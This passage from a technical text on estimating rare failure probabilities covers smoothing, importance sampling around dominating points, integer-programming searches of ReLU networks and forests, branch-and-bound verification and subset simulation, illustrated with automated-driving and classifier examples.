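| 1 | 2.67 | 0.20 | 0.0055 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 0.20 | 0.0022 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 0.03 | 0.0014 |
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 0.0013 |

At k = 1, the smoothing moves the surface a third of a standard deviation towards the origin. At k = 100, the bumps hardly overlap, so the middle of each piece is almost flat again. Between k = 5 and k = 20, the estimate stays between 0.0021 and 0.0022. An analyst should look for this kind of stability before trusting the result. In a deep network, later layers can magnify the error from earlier ones, so the analyst should also compare the smoothed and original outputs at inputs near the design point.

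Structural engineers have long smoothed their material models. In *Strategies for finding the design point in non-linear finite element reliability analysis*, Haukaas and Der Kiureghian (2006) use a bilinear model with a rounded corner and two other models that yield gradually. They also prove that sudden elastic unloading, when a yielding material springs back, does not make the gradient discontinuous, so it needs no smoothing.

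Barbato and Conte (2006), in *Finite element structural response sensitivity and reliability analyses*, measured how smoothing affects the search for the design point and its result. They modelled a small steel frame with two random inputs, the load and the yield force. One version used a bilinear material, and two others used a smooth material law with a parameter that controls how sharply the curve bends at yielding. They defined failure as a roof displacement above 42.5 millimetres, an unrealistically low limit that places the design point exactly on a kink. At this limit, failure is more likely than not, so β is negative.

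| Material | Steps to converge | β | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | did not converge | −1.29 (exact) | 0.910 (exact) |
| Smooth, gentle bend | 7 | −1.44 | 0.925 (first-order) |
| Smooth, sharp bend | 11 | −1.32 | 0.907 (first-order) |

With the bilinear material, an improved version of HL-RF cycled endlessly among three points, and two general-purpose optimisers also failed. Smoothing fixed the search but introduced a small error in β. The error hardly matters at a failure probability of 0.9, but at β = 3 the same error would multiply the failure probability by 1.6 for the gentle bend and by 1.1 for the sharp one.

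Barbato and Conte also computed how often the frame's displacement crosses a limit during an earthquake. This calculation is more delicate because it depends on the small difference between two failure surfaces a ten-thousandth of a second apart. The computed rate at the chosen instant was 21 crossings per second with the gentle bend and 58 with the sharp bend. The search failed again for the bilinear material, so there was no reference value. They add that even with a smooth material, the gradient can still jump if the time steps are too coarse.

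Some kinked models don't need smoothing or rewriting. For the frame, the design point lies on a kink only if the limit is between 42.22 and 43.07 millimetres. In *Finite Element Reliability Methods in Earthquake Engineering Practice*, Haukaas (2004) analysed a truss with bilinear members and 392 random inputs, and found the design point in seven evaluations of g and its gradient. The first-order estimate of the failure probability was 0.029, while importance sampling around the same point gave 0.045.

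For steel, a smooth law may also describe the material better. Barbato and Conte note that theirs agrees very well with tests on reinforcing bars, so the kink is an approximation. The learned controller in the car, however, is a ReLU network that does have kinks. A softplus version is a different controller, and its failure probability is of interest only if it is close to the original's.

Smoothing a decision is even riskier. If a planner steers either left or right around an obstacle, a weighted average of the two commands may lead straight into it.

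### Averaging over noise in the inputs

Adding noise to the inputs smooths any system without changing its code. For a point u, let p(u) be the probability that u + σw fails, where w is a vector of independent standard normal variables. The function p is smooth even if the system outputs only pass or fail.

Its smoothness has a precise limit. Take σ = 1, so that p(0) is the ordinary failure probability P, and shift the mean of the inputs by a vector δ. Consider all possible failure sets with the same P. The one that gains most from the shift contains the points whose density rises by the largest factor. At a point x, that factor is exp(δ·x − |δ|²/2), which grows with δ·x, so the best choice is a half-space perpendicular to δ. Its probability after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(P) + |δ|). By the same reasoning, the failure set that loses most is the half-space facing the other way. For any failure set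 that has a probability at all,

|Φ⁻¹(p(δ)) − Φ⁻¹(p(0))| ≤ |δ|.

For example, if the failure probability is 0.00135, shifting the mean by half a standard deviation in any direction leaves it between 0.00023 and 0.0062. The same bounds hold for a half-space and for a tree ensemble with a million cells. If the noise has standard deviation σ, |δ| becomes |δ|/σ.

To defend against adversarial examples, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, classify many noisy copies of an image and return the most common label. If noise of width σ leaves the label unchanged with probability p_A, no change to the image shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p_A) can alter the majority vote. At σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, that distance is 0.58. This guarantee holds for any classifier. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) extends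 the result to any function with values between 0 and 1, and *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) gives an independent proof.

The smoothed probability also has a gradient that requires only pass/fail outcomes:

∇p(u) = (1/σ) × the mean of w · 1[u + σw fails].

The formula sums the noise vectors that caused failure and divides the result by the total number of samples and by σ. In the earlier example of a jump, finite differences never gave the right direction. With σ = 0.3 and 1,000 samples around the same starting point, the formula typically gives that direction to within about 3 degrees.

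The method works only if some samples are failures. At the origin of that example, with σ = 0.3, the boundary is 10σ away and the probability p is about 10⁻²³, so no feasible number of samples would include a failure. Noise averaging can refine a search that is already close to the failure surface, but it cannot guide a search there from far away.

### The bias from added noise

Noise that the real system does not have makes failures look more common. Suppose the failure set is a half-space at distance β. Along the perpendicular direction, the original input has variance 1 and the added noise has variance σ², so the apparent failure probability is

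Φ(−β/√(1 + σ²)).

For σ = 0.3, the square root is 1.044. At β = 3, the apparent distance is 2.87 and the probability is 0.0020 instead of 0.00135, or 1.5 times the correct value. At β = 5, the apparent distance is 4.79 and the probability is about 2.9 times the correct value, so the same amount of noise causes a larger relative error when failure is rarer.

Taking a majority vote at each point, as Cohen and colleagues do, removes this bias for a half-space, where the vote changes exactly at the original boundary, but not for other shapes. In the earlier example, where failure requires both sensors to misread by more than 2.12, a majority vote with σ = 0.3 moves the nearest failure from distance 3 to 3.23, so the system seems safer than it is.

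Another option is to split the existing noise instead of adding more. If v and w are independent standard normal vectors, √(1 − σ²) v + σw is also standard normal. Averaging over w for each v, and then over v, therefore gives the original failure probability without bias.

### Smoothing to choose the samples, not to count them

A more general solution is to use a smoothed function to decide where to sample and the original pass/fail outcome to count failures. The smoothing can then make the calculation less efficient, but it does not bias the estimate.

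Sequential importance sampling draws from a series of densities proportional to

Φ(−g(u)/σ) φ(u),

with σ decreasing from one stage to the next. *Multilevel Sequential Importance Sampling for Rare Event Estimation* (2019) and *Sequential active learning of low-dimensional model representations for reliability analysis* (2021) both describe this scheme. The factor Φ(−g/σ) is a smoothed indicator: close to 1 deep in the failure set, one half on the failure surface and close to 0 where the system is clearly safe. Each stage reweights the samples from the one before and then moves them by random steps. The average weight at each stage estimates the ratio between two successive probabilities, and multiplying the ratios gives the final estimate.

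For a single input with g = 3 − u, the smoothed probability has the same formula as the noise bias:

| Smoothing width σ | Smoothed probability | Ratio to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.171 | |
| 1 | 0.0170 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.0020 | 0.12 |
| 0 (original outcome) | 0.00135 | 0.66 |

The last ratio removes the 1.5-fold inflation. The analyst estimates it by averaging a weight over all samples, where the weight is 1/Φ(−g/σ), which lies between 1 and 2, for failing samples and 0 for safe ones.

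The cross-entropy method can use smoothing in a similar way. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes the method as fitting a simple sampling density, or a mixture of them, to a sequence of increasingly rare failure regions. The standard version learns from only a fixed fraction of the samples at each stage, according to *Improvement of the cross-entropy method in high dimension for failure probability estimation* (2020), whereas an improved version uses them all, weighted by a smoothed indicator. *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation* (2020) gives the stopping rule, under which the smoothing is narrow enough when the ratio of the true indicator to the smoothed one varies little between samples. The final samples then go into the ordinary importance sampling formula, which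 uses the true indicator.

As with design-point importance sampling, neither method guarantees that the samples reach every failure region.

A smoothed indicator is a smooth function of g's value, so it is constant across any region of inputs where g is constant. If g is 1 for every safe run and −1 for every failure, the smoothed indicator has only two values. All safe samples then get the same weight, however close they came to failing, and a batch without failures doesn't indicate which direction leads toward failure. For a pass/fail simulator, the analyst must therefore first define a margin, a continuous measure of each run's distance from failure.

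### Changing the quantity: the buffered failure probability

In 2010, Rockafellar and Royset proposed replacing the failure probability with the buffered failure probability. This is the probability of the group of worst outcomes, those with the lowest g, that is just large enough for its average g to reach zero. The group contains near misses as well as all the failures, so the buffered value is never below the ordinary one.

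Dahl and Huseby (2019), in *Buffered environmental contours*, give an example in which the margin is normal with mean 2.5 and standard deviation 1.5 (their g has the opposite sign). The failure probability is 0.048. Outcomes with a margin below 0.743 have an average margin of zero, so the buffered failure probability is the probability of those outcomes, 0.121. For a normal margin with β = 3, the buffered failure probability is 0.0035, which is 2.6 times the ordinary failure probability. This ratio approaches e ≈ 2.72 as β grows.

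The case for using the buffered failure probability is strongest in design. Two flood defences may fail equally often, but the one that lets in more water when it fails has the higher buffered failure probability. *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (2021) writes this measure as the failure probability plus a probability of near-failure. The range of outcomes counted as near-failure depends on how frequent and how large the extreme outcomes are.

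Optimisation also becomes easier. With a fixed set of samples, the failure count changes in whole steps as the engineer adjusts a design, while the average of the worst outcomes changes gradually if g does, so standard optimisation algorithms can work with it. *Gradients and Subgradients of Buffered Failure Probability* (Royset, 2021) derives formulas for the measure's sensitivity to design parameters, including subgradients, which replace the gradient where a function has kinks. *S-BORM* (2022) applies the measure to systems with several components, and *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022) lists uses in natural hazards, classification and finance.

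The main objection to the buffered value is that it needs a margin whose size is meaningful. Dahl and Huseby point out that it requires the distribution of g, not just the failure set. With a pass/fail response, the result depends on the arbitrary scores assigned to each outcome. If safe runs score 1 and failures score −1, an equal probability of safe runs balances the failures, so the buffered value is twice the failure probability P. Scoring safe runs 10 and failures −1 gives 1.1P, while scoring safe runs 1 and failures −10 gives 11P.

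A margin built to guide a search can have the same defect. Gyllenhammar's g adds a fraction of braking capacity to a speed in metres per second. This is harmless in subset simulation, which uses only the order of the samples, but an average of such values has no clear meaning. Measuring the impact speed in kilometres per hour would change the buffered value, even though the same collisions would count as failures.

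## Sampling around the nearest points, and finding all of them

Design-point importance sampling needs neither a smoothed model nor a rewritten g, because it runs the original model on every sample.

### What the weights repair

If the samples come from a normal density centred on u⋆, a failing sample v has the weight

w(v) = exp(β²/2 − u⋆·v),

and a safe one counts as zero. The average of these values has the expected value P whatever the shape of the failure set, because the weight exactly cancels the change of density at every point. A kink, corner or jump therefore cannot bias the estimate. It can only increase the spread of the weights, and with it the number of samples.

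FORM and both forms of SORM misjudged the earlier surface with two large folds. Sampling around the design point is correct on average for that surface and takes about 520 samples to be accurate to within 10%, compared with 340 for a flat surface. It still takes about 520 when the folds run diagonally across 100 sideways directions, where point-fitting missed them altogether. This is because the weight depends only on the coordinate along u⋆, and the sideways coordinates keep their original distribution.

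Sampling around the nearest point takes more samples when that point is a corner. In the example where ten sensors must all misread, failure requires every coordinate to exceed 0.95. If the samples are centred on the corner, each coordinate exceeds 0.95 half the time, so only 1 sample in 1,024 fails. Estimating the failure probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ to within 10% then takes about 690,000 samples. That is far fewer than the 4.6 billion required with plain Monte Carlo, but 2,000 times as many as for a flat surface at the same distance. Moving the centre deeper into the failure set, to 1.3 in every coordinate, only halves the number of samples required. With 100 sensors and samples centred on the corner, 1 sample in 2¹⁰⁰ fails, so in practice the estimate is always zero.

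### What happens when a point is missing

Suppose a system with one input fails when u ≥ 3 or u ≤ −3.2. The failure probability is 0.00135 + 0.00069 = 0.0020. An analyst who knows only the design point at 3 draws 10,000 samples around it. Each sample has about a one in 3.5 billion chance of falling below −3.2, so almost certainly none does. The analyst reports 0.00135 with a standard error of 0.000025 and cannot tell from the samples that this estimate is too low.

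The estimate is still unbiased, because any sample that did land below −3.2 would have a weight of at least 1.3 million, and such samples would make up the difference on average. Reaching 10% accuracy would take about 82 billion samples, compared with 49,000 for plain Monte Carlo.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove a general version of this. Failure occurs at u ≥ γ or u ≤ −kγ, with k between 0 and 3, and all samples come from around γ. As γ grows, the estimator's variance relative to the squared probability grows exponentially, but the variance computed from the samples grows only polynomially. The estimate settles at Φ(−γ), which omits the region u ≤ −kγ. If k is below 1, that region is the nearer one and contains most of the failure probability.

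Because the upper limit for k is 3, a huge theoretical variance doesn't always mean the answer is wrong. With γ = 3 and k = 2, the theoretical variance is enormous, but the missed region has a probability of only 10⁻⁹, so 0.00135 is correct for any practical purpose.

A simple precaution is to draw a tenth of the samples from the original density. No weight can then exceed 10. In the example, 1,000 of the 10,000 samples would come from the original density. There is an even chance that at least one would fall below −3.2 and reveal the missing region. For much rarer failures this reveals nothing, and the analyst has to search for the other points.

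### Dominating points

The points worth finding are the dominating points. Let F be the failure set in standard normal space. A set A of failure points is a set of dominating points if:

1. every u in F satisfies a·(u − a) ≥ 0 for at least one a in A;
2. each a is the nearest to the origin of all the failure points that satisfy its own inequality;
3. removing any point from A breaks the first condition.

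The inequality a·(u − a) ≥ 0 describes the half-space that FORM would use if a were the design point. The ten-sensor corner has one dominating point, the cube with 100 inputs has 200, and the outside of a ball has infinitely many. A complete list of r points sharpens the earlier bound rΦ(−β) to

P ≤ Φ(−|a₁|) + … + Φ(−|a_r|).

Covering the failure set also keeps the weights small. Suppose the samples come from an equal mixture of r normal densities, one centred on each dominating point. A failing sample in the half-space of aᵢ then has a weight of at most r exp(−|aᵢ|²/2). With centres at 3 and −3.2, no failing sample has a weight above 0.022, and 390 samples are enough instead of 82 billion. The bound grows with r, so unnecessary centres increase the number of samples needed.

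### The search by integer programming

Bai and colleagues find the dominating points of a piecewise-linear model one at a time:

1. Find the failure point nearest the origin.
2. Cut away its half-space, by adding the constraint a·(u − a) < 0.
3. Find the nearest failure point in what remains, and repeat.
4. Stop when no failure point is left.

For example, a system with two inputs might fail when either exceeds 3 in absolute value. The first four rounds find (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3), in some order. In the fifth round, the constraints contradict one another. This proves that the list covers every failure point, which restarting a gradient search cannot do.

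Each round is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables may take only the values 0 and 1. For one ReLU unit y = max(0, x), whose input is known to lie between L < 0 and U > 0, the constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ Uz, y ≤ x − L(1 − z), z ∈ {0, 1}.

If z = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y = x, and the first then requires x ≥ 0. If z = 0, the first and third force y = 0, and the second requires x ≤ 0. So z indicates whether the unit is on. The rest of the network is linear, and the quantity to minimise, |u|², is quadratic.

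A network with 20 units has up to about a million on/off patterns. To avoid trying them all, the solver lets some of the z variables take fractional values. This gives an easier problem whose solution is never farther from the origin than the true one. If that solution is farther away than the nearest failure point found so far, the solver discards the whole group of patterns.

How well this works depends on the bounds L and U. At x = 0 with L = −100 and U = 100, a fractional z allows y to be as large as 50 when the true value is 0, so the solver can discard very little. With bounds of −1 and 1, the largest y is 0.5. Bounds that are too narrow are worse, because they exclude real inputs, and the program may then report that no failure points remain when some do.

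For a random forest, one binary variable per split records whether the input lies below the split value, and further variables select one leaf in each tree. The constraints allow a leaf only if the split variables match the path to it, and they require the average of the selected leaf values to reach the failure threshold. The program needs no gradient, so it can handle the flat regions that stop HL-RF at its first step.

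In both cases the numbers of variables and constraints grow in proportion to the size of the model. The solution time can grow exponentially.

### What the efficiency theorem promises

Bai and colleagues prove that their estimator is efficient in the sense that the variance of one weighted sample, divided by the squared probability, grows at most polynomially as the failure threshold γ rises, whereas for plain Monte Carlo this ratio grows exponentially. The proof assumes the same conditions as their earlier result on how fast P decays. A corollary extends the result to mixtures of normal distributions, with a separate search for each component.

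Polynomial growth can still be steep. Moving the ten-sensor corner from β = 3 to β = 6 lowers its probability from 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ to 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ and raises the number of samples needed for 10% accuracy from 690,000 to 13 million. Plain Monte Carlo would need 4.6 billion samples at β = 3 and about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ at β = 6.

The theorem does not give the number of samples needed for a particular threshold or a limit on the solver's running time. It assumes a complete list of points. Like the earlier result, it does not cover forests, although the limit on the weights holds for them too. It concerns the model's failure probability, which may differ from that of the system the model imitates.

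The two-input tests by Bai and colleagues illustrate that last difference. They labelled 2,601 grid points with a known function and fitted a forest of three trees, with about 600 nodes each, and a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 units. The first function has a single failure region. Its nearest point is at distance 4.15, while the search found points at 4.04 for the forest and 4.26 for the network. Both answers are right for the fitted models, but with noise of standard deviation 1, the first-order estimates of the failure probability are 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ for the forest and 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ for the network, compared with 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ for the known function.

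The comparison method drew samples evenly from the whole square and reweighted them. As failures became rarer, the relative error of the estimate for the forest doubled with the dominating-point method and grew eightfold with even sampling.

A second function has two separate failure regions, and the search found one dominating point in each. This is a weak test of whether the second point matters, because the points for the network are at distances 4.16 and 5.51. With noise of standard deviation 1, the farther one contributes only about a thousandth of the total failure probability.

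The telescope test is more demanding. The MAGIC data set uses ten numbers to describe each of 19,020 images from a gamma-ray telescope, and the task is to separate gamma rays from background. Bai and colleagues trained a forest of ten trees and a network with two hidden layers and 20 neurons, which classified 85.6% and 87% of the test images correctly, respectively. They then added normal noise to one correctly classified image and estimated how often the classification changed. This test produced the 53 and 217 dominating points mentioned earlier.

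With 50,000 samples, the 95% confidence intervals were tight at all noise levels. Narrow intervals alone are weak evidence of accuracy, as the example with the missing point shows, but these are more trustworthy because the search ended with a proof that no failure point remained. Dividing the samples equally gives each of the network's 217 points only about 230, however little it contributes. The guarantee of efficiency also holds for unequal shares, so an analyst can give the nearer points more samples.

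### Black-box systems and an upper bound

A traffic simulator can't be written as a short list of linear constraints, but a ReLU network trained on simulator runs can be searched instead. Any failure region the network misses would also be missing from the estimate. Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation (Deep-PrAE), the method of Arief and colleagues, avoids this by deliberately making the learned failure set too large.

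It relies on an assumption called orthogonal monotonicity. Each input is measured so that larger values are more dangerous, and failures are assumed to occur only where all inputs are positive. If a point u fails, the assumption is that every point at least as large in every coordinate also fails. One safe run therefore proves that the whole box between the origin and that run's point is safe. If the car avoids a collision when the vehicle ahead brakes with strength 2 in the first interval and 3 in the second, it also avoids one at strengths 1 and 2.

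The method has two stages:

1. Run the simulator on a first batch of inputs, chosen so that many of them fail. Every safe run proves a box safe. Train a ReLU classifier on the pass/fail results, then shift its threshold until everything it classifies as safe lies inside the proven boxes. An integer program checks this.
2. Find all the dominating points of the classifier's failure set, sample around them, and estimate the probability of that set.

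The learned set contains every real failure, so its probability is an upper bound on P. The second stage doesn't run the simulator. The method guarantees that, with enough samples, the estimate is unlikely to fall below P by more than a chosen fraction. The number of samples required grows only polynomially in log(1/P). This holds even if the classifier is badly trained, though the bound is then looser.

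The bound gets much looser as the number of inputs grows. The box below a random point contains on average a quarter of the probability in its quadrant with two inputs, but only one part in 32,768 with 15. The theorem that Arief and colleagues prove about the excess also weakens as inputs are added. One of its error terms shrinks roughly like n^(−1/d) for n first-stage runs and d inputs, so halving that term with 15 inputs takes about 33,000 times as many runs.

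In a two-input test with a failure probability of 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴, the failure set had two dominating points. The cross-entropy method, fitting a single normal density, found only one of them. It underestimated the probability by about 50%, although its apparent relative error was below 5% over most of the range. Adaptive multilevel splitting, which is closely related to subset simulation, gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low. Deep-PrAE used the samples from the faulty cross-entropy run for its first stage and still returned a valid upper bound.

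The boxes alone also define an outer set, without a neural network. Its rough boundary had 64 dominating points in this test, compared with 2 for the classifier. Arief and colleagues report that the bound from the boxes was up to a hundred times looser. The sets themselves cannot explain this difference, because the classifier's failure set contains everything outside the boxes and so has at least as large a probability. Sampling error is a more likely cause, since the relative error of the box estimate exceeded 500% for the rarest failures, compared with about 40% for the classifier's.

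*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) adds a test in which the failure region is the outside of a five-dimensional ball, which has infinitely many dominating points. At β = 6.7 the exact probability is 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, about 1,500 times the first-order estimate. Mixtures of 25, 50 and 75 normal densities, fitted by the cross-entropy method, all underestimated the probability, with small apparent errors. Classifiers with 10, 15 and 20 hidden units had 49, 80 and 153 dominating points and gave valid upper bounds, which tightened as the number of units grew.

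### The driving experiment

In the main application, one car follows another for 60 seconds. The leading car changes its throttle by a random amount every four seconds, which gives 15 normally distributed inputs. A standard formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, controls the following car, and failure means a collision. The experiment varies how hard the following car can brake, from 2 metres per second squared upwards. An ordinary car can reach about 8 metres per second squared on a dry road.

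With the weakest brakes, the classifier's failure set had 42 dominating points and the boxes had 5,644. Finding the points took four times as long for the boxes, and the boxes gave three times the relative error. Arief and colleagues calculate that checking whether the crash rate is below 10⁻⁸ would take Deep-PrAE 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for plain Monte Carlo. The comparison is biased in favour of Deep-PrAE, which gives only an upper bound on the crash rate, whereas Monte Carlo would estimate the rate itself.

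Plain Monte Carlo produced no crashes, so there is no independent value for the true crash rate. The evidence for monotonicity is also thin, consisting only of two-dimensional slices through the first five of the 15 inputs, with all the others held fixed. The assumption could plausibly fail because harder early braking by the leading vehicle also slows the car behind, which may make a later braking manoeuvre less dangerous. Arief and colleagues describe the task only as close to monotone, which is not enough to guarantee the upper bound.

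A planner that switches between manoeuvres can violate the assumption. For example, the car may brake too late when the vehicle ahead brakes moderately, but swerve safely into the next lane when that vehicle brakes hard, so a larger input turns a failure into a success.

### Giving up the bound for a closer estimate

An upper bound ten times too high is of little use for choosing between two classifiers with similar error rates. In *Certifiable Evaluation for Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems using Deep Importance Sampling*, Arief, Cen and colleagues therefore train the ReLU network to match the failure set as closely as possible instead of enclosing it. They also run the real system on the final samples, so the network only determines where to sample, and its errors increase the estimate's variance instead of biasing it. The method no longer needs monotonicity, but it does not guarantee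 finding every failure region.

They tested it on MicronNet, a traffic sign classifier with 98.7% accuracy, by adding normally distributed noise to images of 32 by 32 pixels. The search could not finish with 1,024 inputs. Although the substitute network had only 72 hidden units, finding 100 dominating points took 72 hours, an average of 43 minutes per point, and the full number of points is much larger. They stopped at 100 and sampled around those.

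| Method | Noise 0.3: ratio to Monte Carlo | Samples for 10% error | Noise 0.2: ratio to Monte Carlo | Samples for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 1 | 90,000 | 1 | 18 million |
| Deep Importance Sampling | 0.91 | 44,000 | 1.02 | 419,000 |
| Deep-PrAE upper bound | 10.0 | 21,000 | 14.3 | 118,000 |

At the lower noise level the misclassification rate was about 2.0 × 10⁻⁶. The estimate agrees with the Monte Carlo reference to within 2%, but this is partly luck, because 18 million random samples contain only about 36 errors at that rate, which makes the reference uncertain by about 17%. The 43-fold reduction in samples does not account for the 72 hours of searching.

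Still, the result shows that an incomplete list of nearest points can be good enough. The 100 sampling densities evidently covered most of the failure probability. But the analyst could know this only because Monte Carlo was feasible at a failure probability of two in a million, which it would not be at one in a billion.

### Adversarial attacks as a faster search

An adversarial attack looks for the same kind of point as the integer program and needs far less computation. Tit and Furon's sampler, described earlier for image classifiers, uses such an attack. If a network has 217 dominating points and random starts are equally likely to lead to each, finding them all takes about 1,300 attacks on average. With 200 gradient steps per attack and two model runs per gradient, that is about 520,000 runs, which a small network can complete in minutes.

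In practice, some failure points attract more of the starts than others, and a series of attacks has no natural stopping point. The Good-Turing rule uses the share of attacks that ended at a point no other attack reached to estimate the share of starts that would lead to points still unknown. If 13 out of 1,300 attacks ended at such points, about 1% of new attacks would reach an unknown point. This estimate measures how easily attacks reach the remaining points, not how much failure probability lies near them.

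The two searches can also work together. The limit on the weights holds whenever the half-spaces cover the failure set, however their centres were found. Attacks can supply the centres, and one integer program can then check whether any failure point lies outside all the half-spaces. If it finds one, the analyst adds that point to the list and checks again. This replaces hundreds of minimisations with a few yes-or-no checks, though these may still be too slow for a large network.

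### Bounding the probability directly

If the network is small enough, branch and bound can replace sampling. It divides the input space into boxes and computes, for each box, limits on the network's output that hold everywhere inside it. If the limits show that the whole box fails, the algorithm adds the box's probability to the lower bound on P. If they show that the whole box is safe, the algorithm discards it. Otherwise, it splits the box and computes limits for the smaller boxes. At any time, the upper bound on P is the lower bound plus the total probability of the undecided boxes.

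The simplest way to compute the limits is interval arithmetic, which carries a range through the network one operation at a time. Take the small network from the first section, y = max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 1), and let failure mean y ≤ −2, which happens when x ≥ 4. On the interval from 3 to 5, the first unit lies between 3 and 5 and the second between 2 and 4, so interval arithmetic places y between −5 and 1. The true range is −3 to −1. The limits are too wide because the calculation ignores that both units depend on the same x. Splitting narrows them:

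| Region near x = 4 still undecided | Lower bound on P | Upper bound on P |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 to 4.2 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3.9 to 4.1 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3.99 to 4.01 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

The true value is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Unlike a confidence interval, these bounds hold with certainty.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, built a fast algorithm from this idea. It processes many boxes in parallel and replaces interval arithmetic with linear approximations of the network, which give narrower limits. They prove that its results are always valid and that, under mild conditions, it eventually answers any question about the probability.

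One test uses ACAS Xu, a family of neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU units. The algorithm took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool, SpaceScanner. On fairness questions, such as whether a hiring network accepts two groups at similar rates, it took less than a minute for cases that another tool, FairSquare, could not settle in 15 minutes.

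These times may not hold for rare failures. Checking fairness typically means determining whether one acceptance rate is at least 80% of another, and rough bounds can be enough for that. To show that a failure probability is below one in a million, the algorithm must keep splitting boxes until the undecided ones together hold less than one millionth of the probability.

The number of inputs is a more basic limit. The undecided boxes lie along the failure surface. If the surface spans four standard deviations in each direction along it, covering it with boxes of width 0.1 takes 40 boxes for two inputs, 2.6 million for five and about 3 × 10¹⁴ for ten. Boxes can be larger where the density is low, but their number still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Boetius and colleagues note that the problem is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a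 logical formula.

Their method also assumes that the network's output cannot change faster than some fixed rate, which rules out jumps. A single decision tree doesn't need the method, because the tree already divides the inputs into boxes, and adding up the probabilities of the failing boxes gives P exactly. A simulator that returns only pass or fail has no such boxes, and no weights from which to compute limits, so the analyst has to work from the outcomes of the runs alone.

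## Estimating from pass/fail outcomes and coarse levels

Plain Monte Carlo simulation needs only the pass/fail outcomes of random runs, not a gradient, margin or model of the failure surface. Its accuracy does not depend on the number of inputs. Estimating the failure probability with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures, which means about a million runs if the probability is 10⁻⁴. At one minute per run, that takes almost two years on one computer or a week on a hundred.

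An analyst can find more failures simply by drawing each input with a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, and then reweights the runs that fail. Vořechovský tried this on a test problem whose failure surface is a wavy circle around the origin, with seven nearest points at distance 3 and a failure probability of 0.0026. A thousand runs gave an estimate of about 0.003 with a relative error of 15%, compared with 62% for plain Monte Carlo. This advantage disappears quickly as inputs are added, because each input that has no effect on the outcome multiplies the required number of runs by about 2.2. Ten such inputs multiply it by about 2,500.

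### Subset simulation, step by step

Subset simulation scales better with the number of inputs, but it needs a way to rank the safe runs. A typical version works like this:

1. Draw 1,000 random inputs and run the model on each.
2. Sort the runs by g and set a threshold so that the lowest tenth, 100 runs, lie at or below it.
3. Start a random walk from each of these 100 points. From a point u, the walk proposes √(1 − s²) u + sw, where w is a new standard normal vector and s sets the step size. It moves there if g is at or below the threshold, and otherwise stays where it is. Nine steps per walk bring the batch back to 1,000.
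4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the threshold would reach zero. Then count the share of the latest batch that fails.

The estimate is that final share multiplied by 0.1 once for each threshold used. The proposal in step 3 preserves the normal distribution, so the walks sample from the original input distribution restricted to the region below the threshold.

With a single input u and g = 3.72 − u, the failure probability is 10⁻⁴. The thresholds are near 2.44, 1.39 and 0.63, and about a tenth of the fourth batch fails, so the estimate is 0.1⁴ after 3,700 runs. If the samples were independent, the estimate's relative error would be 19%, and about 13,000 runs would reduce it to 10%, compared with a million for plain Monte Carlo. Samples from the same walk resemble each other, so the actual error is larger.

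The estimates are also skewed. Breitung repeated subset simulation 500 times on g(u) = β²/2 − u₁u₂ and found that the estimates were far from normally distributed but their logarithms were close to normal. An analyst should therefore compute confidence intervals on the logarithms. With a relative error of 60%, the usual interval of two standard errors on either side of the estimate would include negative probabilities.

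### When many runs have the same value

The ranking breaks down when g takes only a few values. Suppose g is 2 for an ordinary drive, 1 for a near miss and −1 for a collision. Near misses and collisions together make up 2% of drives, and collisions alone 0.01%.

A first batch of 1,000 contains about 20 near misses and usually no collision. The lowest tenth therefore consists of the 20 near misses and 80 ordinary drives, which sets the threshold at 2. Every possible drive has g ≤ 2, so the next level covers the whole input space again. The true conditional probability of this step is 1, but the algorithm records it as 0.1. Each such round lowers the estimate tenfold without bringing the samples nearer to a collision, and some runs never end.

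One fix is to discard every sample that ties with the threshold and count the rest. Here 20 samples remain, so the first factor is 0.02 instead of 0.1. Walks from these near misses produce a second batch, in which about five drives in 1,000 end in a collision. The estimate is 0.02 × 0.005 = 10⁻⁴, which is correct. Reaching a relative error of 10% would take about 50,000 runs if the samples were independent, a twentieth of what plain Monte Carlo needs. If discarding the ties leaves too few samples, the analyst draws more before continuing.

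Another repair is to break ties with a random number between 0 and 1, drawn for each sample. The lowest tenth then consists of the near misses and the ordinary drives whose random number is below about 0.08. The factor of 0.1 is now correct, as long as the walks change the random number as well as the inputs.

Neither repair helps when the response is only pass/fail. All the safe runs tie, so discarding them means sampling until enough failures occur, which is plain Monte Carlo. Random tie-breaking keeps the calculation correct, but each new run still has about the same small chance of being the first failure.

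### Splitting by severity

Levels such as "near miss" and "collision" suit automated vehicles because a simulator can usually report them even when it has no continuous margin. The analyst can also fix them before the first run, which avoids the bias from choosing thresholds by looking at the samples. Breitung criticises derivations of subset simulation for neglecting this bias.

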